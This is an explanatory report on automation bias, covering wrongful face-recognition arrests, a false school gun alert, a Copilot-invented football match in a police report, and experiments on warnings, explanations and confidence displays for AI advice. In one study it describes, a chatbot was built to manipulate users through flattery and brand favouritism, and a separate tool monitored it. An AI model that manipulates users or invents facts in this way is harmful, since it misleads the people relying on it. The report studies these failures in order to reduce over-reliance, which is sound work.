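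Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, initially defended the investigation. On 24 March 2026, he admitted errors and apologised for the damage to public trust. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports that other people came to the attention of police when they finally sent the surveillance photographs for a search.

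Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September. The city has denied all her allegations and asked a judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

West Fargo police had the same lead but did not charge Lipps or anyone else, because their detectives thought they did not have enough evidence. The two departments were investigating different incidents, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a police department could receive this match without treating it as proof. In Fargo, the detective, the prosecutor and the judge who issued the warrant each made a decision in the case, apparently without any new evidence that Lipps had ever been in North Dakota.

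### Why nobody knows the error rate

Calculating an error rate requires a count of mistakes and a count of searches. The 15 known arrests are a poor measure of mistakes because, as Privacy SOS points out, police generally don't tell people that a face search led to their arrest, and people who don't know about the search can't identify it as the cause. Florida police arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 after a low-confidence match. He said that the system had wrongly identified him, but he could not obtain the records he needed to challenge it.

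Cases also take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Others may never come out, for example if an innocent person accepts a plea deal. Arrest counts also leave out people whom police questioned or watched because of a false match but did not arrest.

No complete national count of searches is available either. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be a much higher rate in 10,000 searches than in ten million. A fair assessment would also require knowing how many cases the searches helped solve and how many innocent people they helped clear.

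Laboratory tests cannot fill the gap, because even a perfect measurement of the software would leave out the officer's choice, the lineup and the investigation. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) also points out that most evaluations use better pictures than police usually have. A police department could learn more by recording every search, the officer's decision, the evidence found afterwards and the outcome of the case, then having someone review a random sample.

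### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Some police tools raise alerts without anyone asking for a search, and officers then have to decide quickly whether to act. Live face recognition, for example, compares passers-by with a watchlist. Computer Weekly reports that research by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray on this technology found a "presumption to intervene" among officers, who tended to stop the people the system flagged even when those people were not on the list.

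In October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice when an AI system mistook his empty crisp packet for a gun. The system, made by Omnilert, looks for guns in security footage. Its alert led to an armed response even though someone had correctly rejected it.

The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, saw no gun and cancelled it. The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him, but found no weapon.

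The AI made the first mistake, but the security staff did not over-rely on it and reached the right answer. The system for handling alerts then failed because the warning reached more people than the cancellation did, or at least made more of an impression on them. Training the staff to examine images more carefully would not have prevented this. A cancellation needs to reach everyone who received the alert, and whoever calls the police should have to check the alert's current status first.

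The arriving officers were in a harder position. They had a report of a gun at a school, and if it was true, people could have died while they waited. That makes it more important that an earlier check can stop the response. The district's superintendent said the program had done its job, which was to raise an alert for people to verify. Omnilert also said its process had worked as intended. Both treated the technology and the people as separate systems, much as regulators do when they certify an autopilot but not the pilot and autopilot together.

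### Trying out Clearview AI

Clearview AI made it easy for curious police employees to try a face-search tool that their department had not approved. The company collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites, and offered free trials to people with police email addresses.

BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 public agencies had used or tried Clearview, often without their superiors' knowledge. Some agencies first denied that their employees had used it, then found that they had. The company encouraged casual use. In a 2019 email, it told a police officer in Wisconsin to "run wild" with searches and suggested trying the software on friends, family or celebrities.

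An officer who tests a face-matching tool on their own face is unlikely to hurt anyone. But an officer who finds that the tool works on a colleague may try it on an unsolved case and treat the match as a lead. A few impressive results do not show how well the tool performs on a blurred face at night. The officer may also leave the search out of the case file because the department never approved it, so a later reviewer cannot tell from the file that the suspect's name came from a face match.

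Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after face-recognition software matched her to a picture of a suspect. A bank's investigator had sent the picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran the search and sent back her name and photograph. The investigator told one county's police that the match came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams.

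It isn't publicly known whether the person who ran that search had permission, so this may not be a case of curious use. But it shows how an untraceable search can do harm. By the time the result reached the last two counties, it looked like an identification by a person, so the detectives had no reason to ask about the image quality or the length of the candidate list.

Unapproved technology also played a part in the Lipps case. Zibolski said he and his executive team had not known West Fargo had a face-recognition system and would not have allowed its use in the investigation, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. West Fargo had paid Clearview $1,000 in 2020, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department*, but this does not establish that Clearview's software produced the match. The Fargo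 detectives were ordinary operators using a result from a system their department had never assessed.

### Copilot and the match that never happened

General-purpose chatbots create the same problem in paperwork. In October 2025, officials in Birmingham, England, decided to bar supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa the following month. They relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose report cited an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

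The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of parliament that the force had not used AI and that the mistake came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026, he corrected this, saying he had learned that the mistake came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and he retired days later.

The invented match was probably not the only reason for the ban. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's case that had nothing to do with AI, and concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's work. As with the Chinese ship, people may have accepted a false claim more easily because it fitted what they already believed.

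This error was much easier to catch than a false face match, because anyone could have looked up the fixture in a minute. Using Copilot's answer unchecked was a clear case of what the Delft researchers call weak automation bias. The person who used it was an ordinary operator if the force allowed staff to use Copilot for research, and a curious one if it did not. Either way, Guildford's mistaken evidence to parliament shows that the force could not readily trace where a claim in its own report had come from.

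### What limits and logs can do about curiosity

Fargo responded to the Lipps case mainly by restricting access to face recognition and logging its use. Under a temporary order issued in March 2026, only criminal investigators may use the technology, and a unit commander must approve and track each search. Searches must go through state or federal bodies rather than another police department, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* policy also requires a supervisor to confirm that independent evidence supports a match before the case goes to a prosecutor.

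These rules would probably have stopped the West Fargo match from becoming the basis of a warrant. Whoever approves a search can ask why an officer wants to run a photo from a fake ID, and requiring independent evidence would have exposed how little other evidence the detectives had. But a commander who knows no more about face recognition than the detective may approve a bad search.

Strict access rules can also reduce use overall. Detroit's face searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, after the city adopted stricter rules, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The drop should mean fewer false matches but could also mean fewer useful leads, and the number of searches doesn't show which effect was larger.

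Access limits do little about tools that an officer can open on a personal phone, and a department's log will not include searches run elsewhere. Departments can block websites on their own computers, but they also need to ask where each lead came from. If every warrant application had to identify the software, the image searched and the person who ran the search, an officer would find it harder to use an unapproved result without admitting it or lying.

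Officers often try an unapproved tool because the official one is slow or they don't have one. A department could offer an approved alternative by letting them practise on solved cases, with volunteers' photographs and some searches where the right person is missing from the database. They would see false matches for themselves, and their mistakes could not put anyone in jail. The practice system would have to be separate from live cases, or it would make bad leads easier to produce.

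Approval alone does not make a tool safe. If West Midlands Police had approved Copilot, that approval may have made the false answer easier to trust. Employers also make it unclear which uses are sanctioned when they encourage staff to experiment, as the US defence department has done, without saying which results may be used in real decisions.

### When curiosity becomes abuse

A user can break a rule without being malicious. An officer who tries Clearview on a selfie may be breaking a policy they have never read. An officer who looks up a former partner's new address has a personal purpose that no policy could plausibly allow, and can expect the search to harm someone. Other cases fall in between, such as searching for a neighbour out of nosiness. The officer may not want to hurt the neighbour but is knowingly using police powers to invade their privacy, so calling it curiosity would be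 too generous.

Concealment is often the best evidence that an officer knew a search was wrong. In 2025, police in Evansville, Indiana, said that one of their officers had used Clearview for personal searches and entered genuine case numbers to make them look legitimate. An audit showed that the officer had run too many searches for their workload and that many of the images came from social media rather than crime scenes. The officer resigned.

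A log that only required a case number would not have revealed this; the department had to compare the searches with the officer's actual work. The same audit could also reveal a well-meaning officer who runs dozens of unnecessary searches, but that officer may need instruction rather than punishment. If a department disciplines both officers the same way, curious staff will have reason to hide what they tried, and supervisors will find it harder to learn which tools are already influencing their cases.

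## Which interface changes reduce over-reliance

An audit can reveal that an officer trusted a bad face match, but a better interface might have made the officer doubt it at the time. Designers have tried explanations, warnings, confidence ratings and steps that delay the advice. A good design makes people reject more wrong advice without also making them reject more right advice, and few designs clearly achieve this. In the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

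### The price of extra caution

In a hypothetical example, a tool gives 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. Its users accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so they respond appropriately 80 times out of 100. A new warning lowers these rates to 80% and 40%. Over-reliance falls by a third, but the users respond appropriately only 76 times, because they reject eight more right recommendations and only four more wrong ones.

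Whether a design helps therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, the number of appropriate responses rises only when:

*w* × (fall in acceptance of wrong advice) > (1 − *w*) × (fall in acceptance of right advice)

An interface that improves decisions in an experiment with many planted errors could make them worse with a reliable tool. Suppose a design cuts acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points. If half the advice is wrong, as in some experiments, the design improves decisions as long as acceptance of right advice falls by less than 20 points. If only 5% of the advice is wrong, acceptance of right advice can fall by only about one point before the design does more harm than good.

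This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the tolerable loss in the 5% case rises to more than ten points. A commander choosing targets could reasonably accept many more needless checks than a clerk sorting invoices.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations are supposed to help users spot bad advice by showing the reasons for it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 US clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the AI reduced the drop to 9.1 points, but this difference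 was not statistically significant. With an unbiased AI, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without the maps and 4.4 points with them.

In a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding similar maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

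A heat map shows which part of a scan influenced the AI, but the doctor still has to decide what that part means, so checking the AI's answer may take as much work as making the diagnosis. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat checking advice as a choice people make by weighing the effort against the benefit. They ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze. A difficult maze can take minutes to solve, but checking a drawn route only requires following it to see whether it crosses a wall.

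This result supports the mental-shortcut account of automation bias. Before adding an explanation, designers can time people solving a case alone and checking the AI's answer with the explanation. If checking takes as long as solving, the explanation probably won't reduce over-reliance.

Leaving gaps in an explanation might make users think harder. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made people rely less on wrong answers than no explanation did. But in *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) note that showing the complete solution worked better still. This was presumably because the complete solution was easier to check.

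A written explanation can be easier to check than a heat map. In a controlled experiment with written cases, physicians were better at finding and correcting a language model's errors when it explained its diagnostic reasoning. Including details specific to the case seems to help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with real AI systems. The players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited particular clues in the question.

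But a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered factual questions with a chatbot. Explanations made the answers seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. People then relied more on the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The trivia players also judged explanations partly by features such as quotations, which were not the best predictors of a correct answer.

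### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing interrupts the habit of accepting advice immediately. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants looked at a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions.

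The researchers tried three forms of cognitive forcing. Participants saw the advice only if they asked for it, only after giving their own answer, or only after a wait. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly.

| Share who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
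|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing cut the share of people who followed wrong advice about the ingredient from 64% to 48%. On the same questions, people without AI still did much better than people with it.

The overall result was almost the same with and without cognitive forcing, so participants' accuracy must have fallen when the advice was correct, offsetting most of their gain when it was wrong. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% after correct advice. If the tool had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had behaved the same way, cognitive forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. These estimates are rough, and the drop after correct advice may have been due to chance, but they show how the effect of forcing can depend on how often the tool is wrong.

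Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that users often found the most effective versions of cognitive forcing frustrating or cumbersome. The ratings in the meal experiment give weaker support for this. On a five-point scale, participants' trust in the AI (3.72 with forcing, 3.91 without) and their wish to use the system frequently (3.62 with, 3.78 without) did not differ significantly. They found the system significantly more complex with forcing (2.95 against 2.64), though not more mentally demanding.

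The people who most trusted and liked the system did worst when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose an interface by asking staff which one they preferred could end up with the more dangerous one.

The benefit also depended on the user's "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of people high in this trait who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved when only the choice of ingredient was counted.

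Cognitive forcing failed in a harder kind of task. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) studied 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that three forms of forcing did not reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that a picture of a meal contains the evidence needed to reject bad advice, but a description of a patient does not show whether that person will become violent, so thinking about it more may not help.

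The questions an interface asks can also affect over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task, such as summarising a set of product reviews, before they saw its draft. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered what-if questions about changing a step, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both seemed to bring no extra benefit and may have been worse. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on which one users prefer.

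### Warnings before and during use

A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is easy to add, but most people can easily ignore it. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. The notice applies to every answer, so it doesn't help a student decide which one to check.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports a similar result from a task in which people classified images of dark and light cells. When a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who had not. A group working without AI made errors on only 4% of the same kind of image. The warning made more difference in a later phase, when the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

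Telling people where a tool fails is more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people short descriptions of the kinds of case an AI got wrong. Across three types of task, these descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. But someone first has to discover the pattern of errors, and a model update could make the description wrong.

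The timing of warnings can also matter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that monitors a chatbot for manipulative behaviour, such as flattery or favouring a brand. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63%, which was not significantly different from having no tool. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce the share they followed either.

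The extra step may have distracted participants from the task, although the difference between the two kinds of timely warning could also be due to chance. Four-fifths of the participants never flagged a manipulative message, so the warnings apparently changed people's behaviour without making them good at recognising manipulation. Following a manipulative suggestion is also not quite the same as believing a factual error.

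### Showing doubt

A tool can show its confidence in each answer instead of attaching a warning to every one. This works only if its confidence is higher when it is right. One question in the trivia contest asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Operators most need guidance when they disagree with the tool, but when people and AI disagreed in the contest, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance.

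A language model can also highlight the words it is unsure of. Bo and colleagues compared this highlighting with a disclaimer and with an "implicit answer", which gives the reasoning but leaves the user to work out the conclusion. Four hundred people answered law-school logic questions and made numerical estimates. All three designs reduced over-reliance, and would have looked successful if the study had reported only that, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. People accepted less wrong advice but also lost some of the benefit of right advice, much like the users in the invented example.

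An interface can also describe a concern without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read about people in mental-health crises and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When they were given recommendations from a biased AI, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a risk, their decisions stayed unbiased.

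This is good evidence that wording can protect professionals from a biased tool, and it fits the earlier finding that automation bias is worse when a tool recommends a specific action. But if a flag has little influence on people, they may ignore it even when it is correct, so a design that preserves their original decisions is useful only when those decisions were good.

The tool can also withhold advice when it has little to offer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a personal finance experiment in which an AI either advised on every decision or told users it would advise selectively and withheld advice on some decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when it was selective, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own judgement. People who did not consider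 themselves experts tended to accept less of it.

All the advice in that experiment was correct, so it shows only how abstaining affects acceptance of correct advice. The result is still useful because self-described experts who always received advice accepted less of it over time, although its quality did not decline. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments similarly stopped using AI results because reconciling them with their own judgement was too laborious. An interface that adds a step to every case could also lead people to stop using the AI.

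Readers in the Nottingham mammography study missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing. A tool that abstains needs to display "not assessed", or users may take the lack of output for an all-clear.

### Sources, contradictions and corrections

Links to sources make answers easier to check, and visible contradictions give people a reason to check them. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that features that make checking easier work more reliably than general warnings. This supports linking claims in intelligence reports to the original documents.

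In another study the review cites, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Designers also cannot rely on users noticing contradictions in a tool's output, because a tool can be consistently wrong.

Having to correct an error can discourage people from reporting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct one.

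Having to enter a correction changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. They accepted more wrong figures, which the abstract emphasises, but made fewer needless changes to right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' other characteristics.

Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. With a more accurate tool, there would be fewer errors to miss and more correct figures to leave alone, so requiring a correction might even improve overall accuracy. That requirement would still be a bad design for a drug-safety check, where one missed error can do more harm than many needless queries. The interface for such a check should let a pharmacist stop an order with one click and settle the right dose afterwards.

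Extra effort also has little effect on people who lack the necessary knowledge. Participants caught 82% of the spelling mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong also did no better afterwards than those whose first three were all correct, so a few deliberate errors at the start may not be enough to make users vigilant.

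### The Lahore traffic light

Researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, ran a trial that combined a general warning about a tool with a rating of each recommendation (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted 2 June 2026). It is one of the few trials to test such a design on practising professionals.

Seventy-two physicians took part, all with at least ten hours of training in the use of AI, including practice in evaluating a language model's output. An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had tested whether wrong advice impairs the diagnostic reasoning even of physicians with such training. In the later trial, each physician worked through six written cases adapted from real ones, with symptoms, medical history, examination findings and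 initial test results. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physicians could choose to consult. The researchers had planted a clinically serious error in three of the six recommendations.

The control group saw the recommendations as plain text. When participants in the other group opened a recommendation, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top, as a reminder that it is fallible. Below that, they saw a rating of that particular recommendation, shown as a percentage and a coloured light.

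According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was based on three language models' ratings of their own confidence in the recommendation. The system averaged the ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 and compared the result with ChatGPT's usual accuracy.

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
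| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Qazi and colleagues found that the group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The design probably helped, but the benefit could have been anywhere from slight to almost twice the estimate.

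An average reasoning score does not show how many wrong recommendations the physicians accepted, or whether they kept accepting correct ones. An average gain of 7.6 points could come from a gain of 15.2 on the three flawed cases and no change on the others, or from a gain of 20 on the flawed cases and a loss of 4.8 on the sound ones. In a clinic where ChatGPT was wrong in one case out of 20, the first pattern would raise the average slightly, but the second would lower it.

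The result also can't show which part of the warning worked, because every physician in the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the light. Separating their effects would take four groups, with no warning, the figure alone, the light alone and both together. A hospital would want to know which part worked because the figure is a fixed label that is nearly free to add, whereas the light needs three more AI ratings for every recommendation. If most of the effect came from the figure, physicians may have become more doubtful of everything, whereas an effect mostly from the light would probably mean they directed their doubt to the right cases.

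The light has a more basic weakness, because it depends on the three models detecting the error. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and its recommendation is wrong. If the models rate their confidence at 40%, 60% and 95%, the average is 65% and the light is red. If one model gives 75% and the others give 100%, the average is almost 92% and the light is orange. If all three make the same error as ChatGPT and give 100%, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

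Agreement between the models means little if they make the same mistakes. They come from three companies but may have been trained on much of the same medical text. GPT-5.1 also belongs to the same model family as the ChatGPT version that gave the advice, so its grading was not fully independent.

A false green light could do more harm than no light, because it looks like a second opinion. The trivia contest gives some idea of the danger, since teams failed to take up a correct AI suggestion 64.5% of the time when one AI agreed with their wrong answer. The AI checks added to Maven after the Minab strike carry a similar risk.

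The researchers created the errors by altering recommendations, which may have made the errors easier for the models to catch. ChatGPT would not necessarily make the same errors by itself, and a language model might easily spot a flaw that a person inserted but miss a mistake that it and similar models tend to make. A harder test would use ChatGPT's own wrong answers and report how many received a red, orange or green light.

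The physicians also saw the light only six times, in a supervised session planned to last about 75 minutes. Green required complete confidence from all three models, so in daily use much sound advice might appear in orange. Physicians could learn to ignore orange, as people do with computer security warnings they see repeatedly. A trial of several months could measure whether physicians still slowed down at a red light once the display was familiar.

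### The designs compared

The table marks the groups known to be professionals. All the results come from experiments, and none comes from real work.

| Intervention | Task and AI | Participants | Effect | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | Causes of respiratory failure, AI made to err | 457 clinicians (professionals) | No significant protection from biased advice | More to read, with little benefit |
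| Explanations of the answer | Mazes, simulated AI | 731 people across five studies | Less over-reliance if checking was easier than solving | No help where checking is hard |
| Cognitive forcing | Carbohydrates in meals, simulated AI | 199 online participants | Following wrong advice fell from 64% to 48% | System seemed more complex, and overall accuracy did not improve |
| Cognitive forcing | Risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, biased AI | 373 people | No reduction in the influence of bias | Extra steps without a benefit |
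| Questions about assumptions | AI plans for writing tasks | 214 people | Less over-reliance | No added mental effort, but users preferred a less effective version |
| Warnings at the moment of manipulation | Trip planning and research, chatbot made to manipulate | 150 people | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% | Needs a second system to monitor the chatbot |
| Disclaimers, highlighting or implicit answers | Logic and estimation, language model | 400 people | Less over-reliance | Generally no better appropriate reliance |
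| Sources and visible inconsistencies | Factual questions, chatbot | Chatbot users | Less reliance on wrong answers | Users have to open and understand the sources |
| Flags instead of recommendations | Mental-health crises, biased AI | 438 clinicians (professionals) and 516 non-experts | Decisions stayed unbiased | May also weaken good advice |
| Selective advice | Personal finance, AI always sound | Online participants | Self-described experts accepted more advice | Others tended to accept less |
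| Having to enter a correction | Emissions figures, simulated AI | 2,784 online workers | More wrong figures accepted, fewer needless changes | Little change in overall accuracy |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Six written medical cases, three with planted errors | 72 physicians (professionals) | Reasoning scores rose by 7.6 points | Needs three rating models, and may reassure users falsely if they share an error |

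## What training and organisational rules achieve

All the physicians in the traffic-light trial by Qazi and colleagues had trained in using AI, yet those who saw the warnings reasoned better than those who did not, so the training had evidently left room for improvement. It is harder to tell how much the training had helped, because researchers have rarely compared trained and untrained people using the same faulty tool. The most promising training method is to let people practise with a tool that fails, although they seem to learn to watch only for the kind of failure they have seen.

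### Whether knowing about AI helps

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) suspected that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident, as it can in other fields. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would come closest to relying on it appropriately.

The researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds for each picture and some or all of the aircraft's features were obscured. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The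 AI was simulated, and the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right and whether to attribute it to an AI or a human analyst.

Each participant also received a score for their background in AI. Familiarity (how much they had heard or read about AI) counted for 40% of the score, experience of programming and AI applications for another 40%, and two quiz questions for the remaining 20%. The quiz questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both.

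| Measure of AI background | Chance of switching after AI advice: lowest scorers | At the peak | Highest scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

This is the predicted curve, but the percentages include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the AI's influence rather than over-reliance. Another analysis is more useful. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds and had little background in AI, only about half of the switches to the AI's answer were improvements, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background. People who knew more about AI were apparently better at telling when to follow it.

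People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

The experiment is weak evidence about trained staff. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for military personnel because military personnel would have no advantage at this task. But trained staff do have an advantage at tasks such as reading a mammogram or checking a target. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, and a professional with firmer judgement has more reason to resist bad advice.

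The researchers also measured people's existing background rather than training anyone. People who program or follow AI news may differ from others in ways that the statistical controls missed. Few participants scored near the top of the scale (the average was 0.23 and the highest 0.86), so the fall in switching among experts is less certain than the rise among beginners. A short awareness course, like the Marine Corps' 45-minute one, could conceivably move people from distrust to overconfidence, but someone would have to test that.

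### The Lahore trials of 2025

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a study by Lahore researchers of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The researchers recruited them between June and August 2025. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

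The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
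| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The harm in the flawed cases was probably greater than the 14-point average difference across all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the difference on the flawed ones was 28 points. The averages may also include physicians who never read the bad advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

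The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but it does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. The course prevented almost half of the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points under the same conditions, but none of it if they would have lost 14 points, as the trained physicians did.

An earlier trial by the group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested the benefit of access to a language model. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and 58 physicians trained to use language models completed it. Those with access to the model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

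Both groups had received AI education, so the result is evidence for giving trained physicians the model rather than for training them, although the researchers concluded that it showed the need for AI education. The gain was much larger than in the trial Sánchez described, where access to GPT-4 made almost no difference. It would be wrong to credit the course for the larger gain, because the physicians in Pakistan scored far lower without a model and so had more to gain from one.

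The earlier trial also casts doubt on a common explanation for why physicians with a language model often do worse than the model alone. *Tool to teammate* reports that researchers had suggested physicians lacked skill and experience in writing prompts. The Lahore course taught prompting, yet the model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. Better prompts may help, but physicians also have to recognise when the model is right.

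A hospital could reasonably conclude from the two trials that it should give its trained physicians a good language model and that it needs another way to catch the model's errors.

### Lectures, warnings and practice with failures

A shorter introduction to AI's limits is unlikely to do better than a 20-hour one. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on diagnoses with a chatbot. They still could not reliably tell when the chatbot was helping them and when it was misleading them.

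Knowing that a tool is unreliable does not stop people from relying on it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes a simulated flight task in which an automated aid announced events and recommended responses. Students estimated that the aid detected about 81% of events, below its actual rate of 94%. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed an average of only 0.18 of the same six.

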